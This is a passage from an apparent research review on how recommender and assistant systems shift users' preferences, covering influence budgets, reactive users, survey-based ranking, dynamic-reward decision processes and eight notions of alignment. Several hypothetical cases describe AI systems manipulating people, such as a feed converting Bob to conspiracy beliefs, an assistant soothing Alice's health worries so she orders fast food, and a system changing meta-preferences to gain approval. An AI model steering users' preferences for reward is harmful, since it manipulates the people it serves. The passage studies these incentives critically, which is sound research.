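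### A limit in place of a penalty

A penalty sets a price on moving people, and a policy that earns enough engagement can pay it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit that no amount of engagement can buy off. They call it bounded influence. Write $\theta_t$ for a person's preferences at step $t$, $\pi_0$ for a baseline policy and $d$ for some measure of distance. The gap at each step is

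$$\Delta_t = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right),$$

and designers may use a policy only if

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}\ \text{for every } t.$$

The first condition gives the system a total budget for influence, and Kanwal and Tran intend the second to limit how fast people change.

As written, the conditions do something slightly different, because $\Delta_t$ is the gap between two courses of development at one moment, not the change since the last step. The second condition therefore caps how far a person can ever be from the baseline, but allows her to get there in a single step. The first condition counts the same gap again at every step. If Ana ends up 0.1 away from the baseline and stays there, the total reaches a limit of 2 after 20 steps, even though she is no longer changing.

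Averaging users' preferences before measuring the shift can hide it. If a feed turns half of its undecided users into firm conservatives and the other half into firm liberals, the average view stays the same, so a gap calculated over all of them is zero. The distance that Carroll and colleagues use would register the change, because each of these users now values political posts she would have cared little about before. Designers could also repair the constraint by measuring the gap for each user and then averaging the gaps.

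Kanwal and Tran improve on the random feed by letting the baseline depend on the setting. For an educational system, the baseline might be what a human tutor would have done, so that a pupil's growing enjoyment of algebra doesn't use up the budget. They also point out that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. They ran no experiment, and they leave the baseline, the distance and both limits for others to choose.

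### Users who limit their own drift

Users could also limit preference shifts themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies people who notice that a feed is changing their views and click less as a result. In the model, an opinion is a number between −1 and 1. After a click, a user's new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her friends' opinions and the recommended item. If she doesn't click, the average leaves out the recommended item.

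A passive user clicks with the same probability at every step. A reactive user follows an *adaptive policy*, dividing her probability of clicking by $\kappa > 1$ whenever her opinion is at least a tolerance $\delta$ from where it began.

If we ignore friends, the middle term is Ana's own last opinion. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for her original opinion, 0.2 for her last one and 0.5 for the item. Ana starts at 0, and the app always recommends items at 1. If she clicks every time, her opinion settles at 0.63. If she clicks 60 percent of the time, it settles at about 0.42 on average. Under the adaptive policy, with a tolerance of 0.2 and $\kappa = 1.2$, ten reductions lower her probability of clicking from 60 percent to below 10 percent, and more follow whenever her opinion moves too far. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would carry a user beyond her tolerance, her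 probability of clicking almost surely falls to zero. Ana's opinion then returns to 0.

To do this, she has to give up the app. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much she values the content compared with keeping her opinion, and Mollabagher and Naghizadeh derive a threshold below which the adaptive policy is sure to leave her better off, even over a short period. If her friends keep clicking, though, their opinions move towards the recommendations and pull hers along, so the feed still influences her indirectly after she stops using it.

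The good outcome depends on the assumption that opinions return to where they started once the user stops clicking. Under the biased-assimilation rule in Dean and Morgenstern's model, they don't return, so clicking less would only halt the drift. The policy also requires Ana to remember her original opinion and notice how far she has moved from it, but most participants in the experiment that changed hostile posts on X noticed no effect on their experience.

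Reactive users could still affect a recommender's incentives. If many people clicked less after their preferences had drifted, shifting those preferences would reduce engagement, which would act as a penalty that nobody had to design. But one such user isn't enough. In a simulation with 99 passive users and one reactive user, the platform's overall click rate was almost the same whichever policy the reactive user followed.

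### Towards a trial on real users

Carroll and colleagues tested their penalty only in simulation, and they expect real people to be harder to model. Real preferences also change through beliefs about the world, and the model might need much more, and more varied, data to capture this. The simulated log also made forecasting easier. In half of its trajectories, the recommender showed the full random mix 80 percent of the time, so the network was trained on plenty of behaviour close to the baseline it had to forecast. An ordinary platform's log contains little such behaviour.

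Events outside the app can also distort the predictions. During an election, a feed may show more politics while users' interest in politics rises anyway, and a network trained on that log could overestimate the feed's effect. This problem doesn't arise in the simulation, where users' preferences respond only to their slates.

There is some evidence from a live product for one part of the method, forecasting how users will respond to a policy they have never encountered. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) describe how Google simulated new users of YouTube Music to compare ways of learning their tastes when they join. They report that the simulations reliably predicted how new algorithms performed on the main measures once deployed. The test covered only the short period in which someone joins the service, and it measured what people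 did, not whether their preferences changed.

Researchers outside the companies have less data. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examines whether Amazon's book recommendations have made it harder over time for customers to change their preferences. It uses a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which is higher when a recommender makes such changes harder. The study had access to only a biased fraction of the data that go into Amazon's system.

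A platform could test the forecasts without adopting the penalty. It would train the model on its log, predict how preferences would develop under its current policy and a new one, then randomly assign users to the two policies and run the same-slate comparison suggested earlier. A small third group could get a random feed to check the baseline, though many of these users would probably leave and those who stayed might be unusual. If the groups' choices differed as the model predicted, the platform would have some reason to rely on it when judging the next policy; otherwise, the platform would know not to train anything on those forecasts.

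## Rewarding what users say they value

The remedies described so far limit what a system gains by changing Ana's preferences, but most still treat what she picks as evidence of what she wants. That can be wrong even when her preferences don't change, because she may watch comedy clips for two hours and wish she had stopped after twenty minutes. A company could respond by rewarding the system more for showing Ana what she says she values.

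### A model of watching too much

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move it. A host who refills the bowl because it is empty could be making things worse.

Their model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". In Ana's case, it works like this:

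- After each video, system 2 wants to go on with probability $q$. Until it has had enough, each video is worth $v$ on average.
- Watching a video always costs $W$, the value of what Ana could be doing instead. Once system 2 has had enough, further videos bring only this cost.
- Each video tempts system 1 with probability $p$, which the model calls "moreishness". When that happens, Ana watches the next video whatever system 2 wants.

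System 2 wants $1/(1-q)$ videos on average, and system 1 then keeps Ana watching for another $p/(1-p)$. The expected length of a session, $T$, and its expected value to her, $S$, are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

Ana knows her own habits, so she doesn't open the app if $S$ would be negative. Suppose $q = 0.8$, $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, and the company tries out increasingly moreish videos.

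| Moreishness $p$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos per session | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Value of the session to Ana | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 (she stays away) |

The company sees only the row with the number of videos, where Ana's sessions get steadily longer until she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the longest sessions have zero value to the user. In this example, that happens at ten videos.

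The company can't avoid this by measuring session length more carefully. If it found videos that held system 2's interest for longer, with $q = 0.875$ and no moreishness, Ana would also watch eight videos, but the session would be worth 8 to her instead of 2.

The recommender also can't simply avoid tempting videos, because they may be more enjoyable too. Suppose each video is worth $2 + 0.8p$. Ana does best at $p = 0.5$, where she watches six videos worth 6 in total. The longest sessions, of 13 or 14 videos, are still worth nothing to her in total.

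The company in this model only wants to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from the company mistaking their behaviour for their preferences. Real companies have other goals. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), their leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement to get it. In the model, optimising for retention protects Ana only from the worst feeds, because she returns whether she watches nine videos worth 1 or five worth 5. Real people probably come back more often when they get more out of an app, so retention should be more informative in practice.

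Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is a moral judgement rather than a finding. In their model, the videos don't change what Ana wants, so the conflict is between preferences she holds at the same time.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 to find out whether a real feed had this problem. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had selected for each of 806 American users. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

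Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets the preference reversed, and the algorithm's choices scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it chose also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what users wanted in general, but a poor one for political tweets.

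The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, then kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's own ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and it was less partisan and less hostile.

But the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It also contained fewer attacks on the user's own side, but about as many on the other side. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore give people a calmer feed that also confirms more of what they already think. Breaking ties by hostility instead of at random greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

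Nobody used the third feed. It drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had chosen, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Likes and reposts seem to match people's values better than replies do. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* compared the values expressed in posts with those that users said they held. The average correlations were between 0.22 and 0.41 for posts that people liked or reposted, but −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans for posts they replied to. Yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Changing those weights might bring the feed closer to users' values without any survey, although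 these correlations come from only 961 actions by 149 people.

### Wanting to want something

Ana may enjoy comedy clips and still wish she wanted them less. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such a wish a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommenders frustrate these desires because they learn from behaviour that doesn't reveal them.

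Brown imagines a user who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. She may like videos of the second kind, or this one may just have caught her eye. She may think it was a waste of time and prefer the kind she skipped, or she may prefer a third kind to both. She may also have been hate-watching it, or talking to her spouse while it played. The log is the same in every case, and the system will probably recommend more videos like the second one.

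This shows that a single view reveals very little. But behaviour can reveal second-order preferences when people have a way to act on them, so Brown goes too far in concluding that they can't be inferred from behavioural data at all. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) that let people set screen-time limits they couldn't easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78 percent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks.

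Asking people what they want has a drawback too, because they may not know yet. Brown cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. She might not have realised this if she had received only what she asked for. Brown therefore wants recommenders that let users state their wishes but also show them which other users they resemble, and explain why.

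### The burden of steering by behaviour

If the company doesn't ask Ana what she values, she can try to teach the system by refusing recommendations. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile.

Suppose Ana opens a music app to play something calm while she works. She also likes a singer whose songs distract her but keep her listening longer. Her reflective side decides whether to play what the app offers, and her impulsive side decides how long she listens. The app is designed to maximize listening time, and most of its users want the singer, so it offers the singer first. If Ana refuses, the app infers that she differs from most users and switches to calm music, but she gets nothing from the recommendation she refused.

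Say the singer is worth 8 to her while she works and calm music is worth 10. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, always accepting the singer is worth $8/(1-\gamma)$, while refusing once and then getting calm music is worth $10\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.8, which means a horizon of more than five recommendations. In general, if the tempting item is worth $r_a$ and the better one $r_b$, her horizon must exceed

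$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}.$$

If the singer were worth 9.5, Ana would need a horizon of more than 20. A user who doesn't look that far ahead accepts the singer every time, and her behaviour then serves the app's goal instead of her own.

A button for signalling disinterest makes steering easier. Suppose pressing it takes Ana 1 unit of effort, and the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does. The horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5, because she can press the button and still accept the singer up to half the time. If she accepted more often, the app would gain by continuing to offer the singer.

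Shirali assumes that the app knows each kind of user's strategy and responds perfectly, so a single refusal can be enough. A real recommender may need many. Ana may also have to start again in her next session, since she might want the singer that time. But if enough other users want calm music when they open the app, she can steer its recommendations without giving anything up.

### Surveys and controls on real platforms

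Platforms can ask users what they value through short surveys about individual posts, or through controls such as a "show less" button. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises a day-long workshop with 18 participants from industry and research, who represented seven large platforms. The participants agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in ranking, that survey answers usually correlate with integrity metrics (companies' measures of harmful content), and that using them in ranking can improve retention.

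A platform can add the predicted answer to the ranking score:

$$\text{score} = \text{engagement terms} + w_s\,P(\text{user says she wants more like this}).$$

The effect depends on the weight $w_s$. Suppose a comedy clip scores 0.60 on engagement and has a 30 percent chance of getting a yes from Ana in the survey, while a pottery video scores 0.35 and has an 80 percent chance. With a weight of 0.2, the clip ranks higher, 0.66 to 0.51. With any weight above 0.5, the pottery video ranks higher. A company that sets a low weight can therefore truthfully say that it uses surveys, even if they rarely change what Ana sees.

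Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes using a survey-trained model to predict how much a video will interest the viewer. Videos with high predicted interest get a "modest boost", and those with lower predicted interest are ranked lower. Meta reports more niche content, less generic popular content, and higher engagement and retention. *Retentive Relevance* describes another survey measure, which predicted next-day return better than engagement signals or other surveys did. When a social media platform used it to adjust scores in a 14-day A/B test, engagement, retention and content quality improved.

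These results suggest that companies can sometimes use surveys without acting against their own interests. But the companies mostly judge success by engagement and retention, so the results don't show how much better off users are. We also can't infer much from them about what a company would do if following users' stated wishes reduced retention. A guide that Pinterest produced with UC Berkeley and the Integrity Institute, quoted in Social Media Today, likewise recommends surveys partly because they can increase retention further.

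Surveys are still "far from pervasive" in recommendation, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. Few people answer them, so engagement remains the dominant signal even on platforms that run surveys. Many users also see no point in using controls, and those who do use them often struggle to get the recommendations they want.

Brown replies that this evidence is about today's controls and that people might use better ones more. One proposal, called middleware, would let people connect their accounts to outside services that rank their feeds. Another would let Ana tell a language model in ordinary words what she wants to see. Brown presents no trial of either.

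### How would a company measure success?

Engineers who build recommenders can object that none of this gives them a clear target. Nearly everyone would rather have their current recommendations than random ones, so the system is already aligned with its users in a weak sense. It is much harder to say how far it falls short of a higher standard.

Suppose a video service starts recommending the documentaries that subscribers say they want, instead of the crime shows they watch, and more subscribers cancel. They may have wanted crime shows all along, or they may have realised that they would rather not subscribe, and the cancellations alone don't show which. The service might argue that it earns money from subscriptions, not viewing hours, so people who keep paying must be getting what they want.

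That last argument is weak because staying shows only that a service is worth something to a user, not that it serves them well. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, Ana keeps returning even when moreish videos have destroyed most of the value of her sessions.

The rest of the objection is stronger, because a survey answer is only another indirect measure of what a session was worth. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. These people seemed no less happy than before, and some seemed happier. Such experiments can help judge a platform as a whole, but not a single recommendation.

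### The answers can shift too

Even if every user answered every survey, the feed would already have influenced the people answering. In the two-topic example, the reward could instead be 1 whenever Ana says she wants more posts like the one she just saw. If each showing of topic B raises her chance of saying yes just as it raised her chance of clicking, the arithmetic is the same, and a system with a discount factor above 0.80 gains by showing B until she asks for more of it. In the causal diagram, the path through her interests now ends at a survey answer instead of a click.

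As with predicted clicks, using a model to predict Ana's answers removes this incentive only while the company keeps the model frozen, and a frozen model goes out of date. Even a myopic ranker could influence the answer she gives right after seeing a post, just as assistants trained on user ratings can influence those ratings.

Brown notes that people sometimes form a preference only when someone asks about it, so a survey can create some of the preferences it is supposed to measure.

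Answers may still be harder to shift than clicks, since Ana has to stop and think before answering. But switching people to X's ranked feed changed their survey answers on policy within about seven weeks. If Ana says in January that she doesn't want conspiracy videos and in June that she does, both answers may be sincere, and the company still has to decide which one to reward.

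## Which preferences should count when they change over time

Ana said no to conspiracy videos in January and yes in June, and she was sincere both times. Most of the remedies described so far would settle which answer counts without anyone discussing it. A preference model frozen in January follows the first answer, and a ranker retrained every day follows the second. The penalty on preference shifts gives some weight to both, and to the preferences Ana would have had if she had spent those months on a random feed. Engineers can't avoid the choice, because training requires a score for tonight's slate, and Ana would have scored it differently in January than in June.

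People sometimes ask a system in advance to ignore what they will want later. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up content and endorses what the assistant did, but she might have been horrified by it when she made her original request.

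People also change their answers when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Their choices don't show whether they were tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or had worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better.

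### A decision process in which the person changes

An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues define a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, in which the person's reward function can change and the system's actions can change it. It has five parts:

- $S$, the possible states of the world outside the person.
- $\Theta$, the person's possible cognitive states. Each one, $\theta$, covers anything in her that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
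- $A$, the actions open to the system.
- $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$, the probability that an action leads to a new state of the world and a new state of the person.
- $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, a reward function for each $\theta$.

The same event can therefore have several values. If an app shows Bob a conspiracy theory, the model contains both the value Bob now gives to being shown it and the value he would give to that if he believed the theory.

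Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the total that a policy $\pi$ can expect to earn over a horizon of $H$ steps when $R_\theta$ scores every step. A policy is optimal with respect to one $\theta$ if no other policy has a higher $EU_\theta$. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. In symbols, no $\pi$ satisfies

$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} EU_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

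Treating $\theta$ as part of the ordinary state, with a single reward function that depends on it, does not by itself remove the ambiguity. Carroll and colleagues prove that designers can always turn the problem into an ordinary decision process, but only after they have decided how to score a whole course of events.

### Bob before and after

The system can show Bob conspiracy content, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views. He would value the two actions as follows.

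| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

The case is normatively ambiguous because the best policy depends on which of his views we judge it by. If we use his original views, the best policy is never to show him this content, even if he somehow became a believer, but if we use the believer's views, it is always to show it.

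Suppose the system adds up the rewards Bob gives at each moment, as a recommender does when it uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement. Only the first exposure then has a negative reward, so over a horizon of $H$ steps, showing the content every time gives a total of $100H - 200$, while doing nothing gives $10H$. With a horizon of two, doing nothing is better, at 20 compared with 0. With a horizon of three, showing the content is better, at 100 compared with 30, and each further step increases the difference by 90.

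Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this. Every exposure then lowers the score by 100, however much he comes to enjoy it, so the best policy is to leave him alone.

But if Bob is already a believer when the app first meets him, the same rule leads to the reward lock-in described earlier, and the system does best by keeping him a believer. Asking him every few months what he wants may not end the lock-in, since a believer will sincerely ask for more of the same. Lock-in can also hold back a change that a person needs. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot could go on encouraging that thinking even if he would soon have questioned it himself.

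Carroll and colleagues test the intuition that the believer's views should be ignored because the app produced them. They keep Bob's table of rewards but replace the conspiracy theory with a nudge to exercise. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her. Once she is energised, she wants the nudges, including when she is tired in future.

Many people would side with Bob's original views but with Diana's later ones. A rule that uses only the rewards and the transition probabilities must treat the two cases alike, so it contradicts one of these judgments. Someone who thinks the trainer should leave Diana alone doesn't face this problem. Designers could also add to the model whatever distinguishes the cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for every kind of influence a real system might have.

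### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximise. Most are sums of $R_\theta$ over the course of events and differ mainly in which $\theta$ they use.

A third case, from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), helps to separate them. A man, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing this ambition. An AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it. If it did, he would hate the life and value each step of it at −10.

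The table shows what the best policy does in each case, with a horizon of at least three steps where the notion looks ahead.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Bob, not yet a believer | Derek, not yet a poet | Diana, tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Nudges her |
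| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as she would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not change how she develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
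| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | That of one self the designers select | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | That of every self the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it. But it permits any influence that leads to higher rewards later, even influence that every version of the person opposes. Suppose Ana gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After being influenced, she gives them 25 and 20. Either way, she would rather be left alone. Over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50 points, while influencing her for nine steps and stopping at the last earns $0 + 8 \times 20 + 25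 = 185$.

The second total is higher only because Ana uses bigger numbers after she changes. Real-time reward assumes that a point means the same to every self. If it doesn't, Bob might protect his original views by exaggerating how much he dislikes conspiracy theories, but as a believer he could exaggerate in the other direction, and each self could keep outdoing the other indefinitely.

**Final reward** uses the person's preferences at the end, because people often understand an experience better once it is over. Carroll and colleagues compare it to training a language model on the judgements of people who have just read its replies. It permits almost any influence that the person approves of by the end. The system has an incentive to convert Bob even with a horizon of one step, because his original objection doesn't count towards the reward. With Derek, the highest-scoring policy pushes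 him into poetry at every step but the last. His old ambition then returns, and he approves in hindsight of years that he hated at the time.

**Initial reward** causes lock-in, as with Bob, but Derek's case shows that it can also drive a person away from the preferences it is meant to serve. His original ambition makes poetry valuable at every step, and his later misery doesn't count, however bad it gets.

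**Natural shifts reward** takes into account that people change even without the system. It resembles some of the baselines used for path-specific objectives and safe shifts. Left to himself, Derek would keep his ambition, so a system that follows this notion would also push him into poetry. The notion also assigns no value to helping someone develop better preferences than she would have developed on her own.

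**Constrained real-time reward** allows only policies under which the person develops exactly as she would without the system. This protects Bob and Derek, but it also rules out a trainer who gets Diana to like exercise. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

**Myopic reward** has the limits described earlier, and a system trained with it can still influence users whenever the first step brings immediate reward. Such a system doesn't steer Bob toward conspiracy theories at first, but it keeps showing them to him if he already believes them. It pushes Derek into poetry because his ambition makes the first step valuable.

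**Privileged reward** works well if the designers pick the right self, but which self to pick is the original question. One candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004), roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Such people are hypothetical, so no one can ask them what they want. Even a sensible choice can do harm, since a designer who privileges Derek's ambition will make him miserable.

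**ParetoUD**, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, permits influence only if it is unambiguously desirable. Every self the person could become must consider the policy at least as good as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is again the expected total according to $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must use one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both consider either one better than staying stuck, so an assistant may encourage either. This rule doesn't require comparing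 one self's points with another's.

The problem is that the rule gives every possible self a veto, including selves that only manipulation could produce. Diana can veto the nudge because she doesn't want it while she is tired. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the test, so in practice the rule would probably often lead to doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues had already named this caution as the rule's main drawback, and suggested that designers should perhaps reconsider building the system if nothing else passes. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a feed, since an app has to show Ana something when she opens it.

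### How much the comparison proves

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Simple examples can support this conclusion, because one counterexample is enough to show that a rule fails in some cases. Carroll and colleagues also assume that designers know every reward function and how it changes. Real designers know much less, and even with full knowledge it remains hard to choose which of a person's selves should count.

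However, the failure of these eight notions doesn't prove that every notion fails. A ninth might work better, or designers might use one notion for news and another for language lessons. The examples also can't show how often these failures would happen on a real feed.

The word "undesirable" also expresses a moral judgement. Carroll and colleagues label each result as acceptable, unacceptable or hard to assess, and say that readers may disagree. Someone who thinks only satisfaction at each moment matters could accept Bob's conversion. The comparison between Bob and Diana applies beyond the eight notions, to any rule that uses only rewards and transitions. But it depends on the intuition that the two cases should be judged differently, and on a model that leaves out the reason for judging them differently.

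### Preferences about being changed

One possible reason is that Diana wishes she liked exercise, while Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Wishes like Diana's are *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences and how they may be changed. Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender has to learn users' meta-preferences, because causal analysis alone can't distinguish a welcome shift from an unwelcome one.

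A meta-preference may concern what someone likes now, like the second-order desires that Brown discusses, or what she will like in future. For example, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. The two kinds can differ, since someone with a guilty pleasure doesn't necessarily want to lose it.

People also have preferences about how their preferences change. They generally welcome changes they begin themselves by learning or trying things, but not changes that someone else makes without their permission.

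The framework of Carroll and colleagues can express such wishes only indirectly, through the value a person gives to the system's actions. They suggest letting reward functions also evaluate changes from one reward function to another. Diana could then give a positive value to becoming someone who likes exercise, and Bob a negative value to becoming a believer, so their cases would no longer be identical.

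Kanwal and Tran use meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do to improve someone's well-being. One limit, which they call *inner coherence*, concerns conflict between a person's momentary wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values. If $D_t$ measures that conflict at step $t$, designers may use a policy only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D_t \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount of conflict they tolerate. This would count against an app that gets Ana to crave comedy at midnight when she wants to be rested for work. But a system could also reduce the conflict by changing her values to match her cravings. A Bob who believes in conspiracies wholeheartedly may have less inner conflict than one who still has doubts.

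A more general problem is that systems can influence meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin think these are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish. But they acknowledge that a recommender could aim to change a user's meta-preferences first, and then change her preferences with her approval.

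Suppose the app needs Bob's permission before it shows him conspiracy theories. It could start with videos that praise people who question everything. If five of these earn nothing, the app gives up the 50 points it would have earned by doing nothing. If Bob then welcomes a conspiracy theory and gives it 100, that step earns 90 more than doing nothing would have, which more than covers the loss. In a dynamic-reward process, his meta-preferences are part of $\theta$, and a system that optimizes for later rewards can gain by changing them, just as it can by changing anything else in $\theta$.

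Appealing to preferences about meta-preferences raises the same problem one level up. The economist David George, in 2001 work that Carroll and colleagues discuss, replied that most preference changes don't affect second-order preferences. Even when both levels change, he argued, one can still judge whether a person is better off as long as the two levels don't change in tandem. That is plausible for many ordinary changes in taste, but a recommender that gains most by changing both levels together would have an incentive to do so.

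A company could record Ana's meta-preferences in January and never reward the system for changing them. This would protect them, but the system would keep following them even if she later had good reasons to revise them. Meta-preferences help designers tell which changes are welcome, but designers must still decide whether to trust the earlier or the later meta-preferences.

Ashton and Franklin leave open how easily a recommender could change users' preferences. In a 2022 paper with two colleagues, they had already called for a coordinated research effort on preference change across many disciplines. Researchers could measure which preferences change and how fast, but measurement alone can't settle which ones should count.

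### Telling help from manipulation

Designers can't solve this by forbidding all influence, because some services exist to change people. A tutor who gets a pupil to enjoy algebra has done well. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies deliberately shape preferences through moral education and efforts to reduce smoking and addiction. They also cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how inequality shapes what people want, which gives another reason not to take existing preferences at face value. If a woman has learned to expect little, for example, a system that satisfies only her current preferences may keep her expectations low.

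The literature offers several criteria for telling such help from manipulation, including disclosure. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users how an item is likely to change their preferences before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show Ana its mistaken inference that she likes 1970s musicals and let her correct it. But warning users about preference shifts requires forecasting them reliably, and the methods for doing so have so far worked only in simulation. Disclosure also isn't enough by itself. Ashton and Franklin argue that people can be aware of manipulation, understand how it works, and still be manipulated.

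They therefore propose asking for consent as well, which suits a large, foreseeable change better than a gradual one. In the earlier example with a small step size, Ana came to prefer lectures to comedy after seventy lectures, but no single lecture changed her preferences much. Asking her before each one would be tiresome and would miss the cumulative effect, so she would have to consent to a whole course of recommendations. She may also find it hard to judge how much she would value an interest she has never had.

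Judging a change by whether the person endorses it afterwards avoids that difficulty. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and required people to approve both before and after. The reflective endorsement that Kanwal and Tran propose uses only the person's final preferences, so Bob the believer and Alice with her fast food would both pass. Bob's conversion would fail Pettigrew's test, but so would the nudge to Diana if the trainer asked her while she was tired, even though she might well agree on a better day.

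These criteria could conflict in the case of Ellie House, the journalist who came to realise she was bisexual partly through her recommendations. She hadn't asked for that discovery, and it would have been presumptuous for an app to request her consent to it. If she was glad of it afterwards, her later endorsement would count in the app's favour.

Respect for reasoning concerns how a preference changes. Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in a way that is "epistemically grounded", and Keswani and colleagues treat changes from reflection as legitimate and changes from fatigue as noise. By this standard, it matters whether Bob changed his mind after weighing good evidence or because the same false claims kept appearing in his feed, and his later approval of the result doesn't make the process any better.

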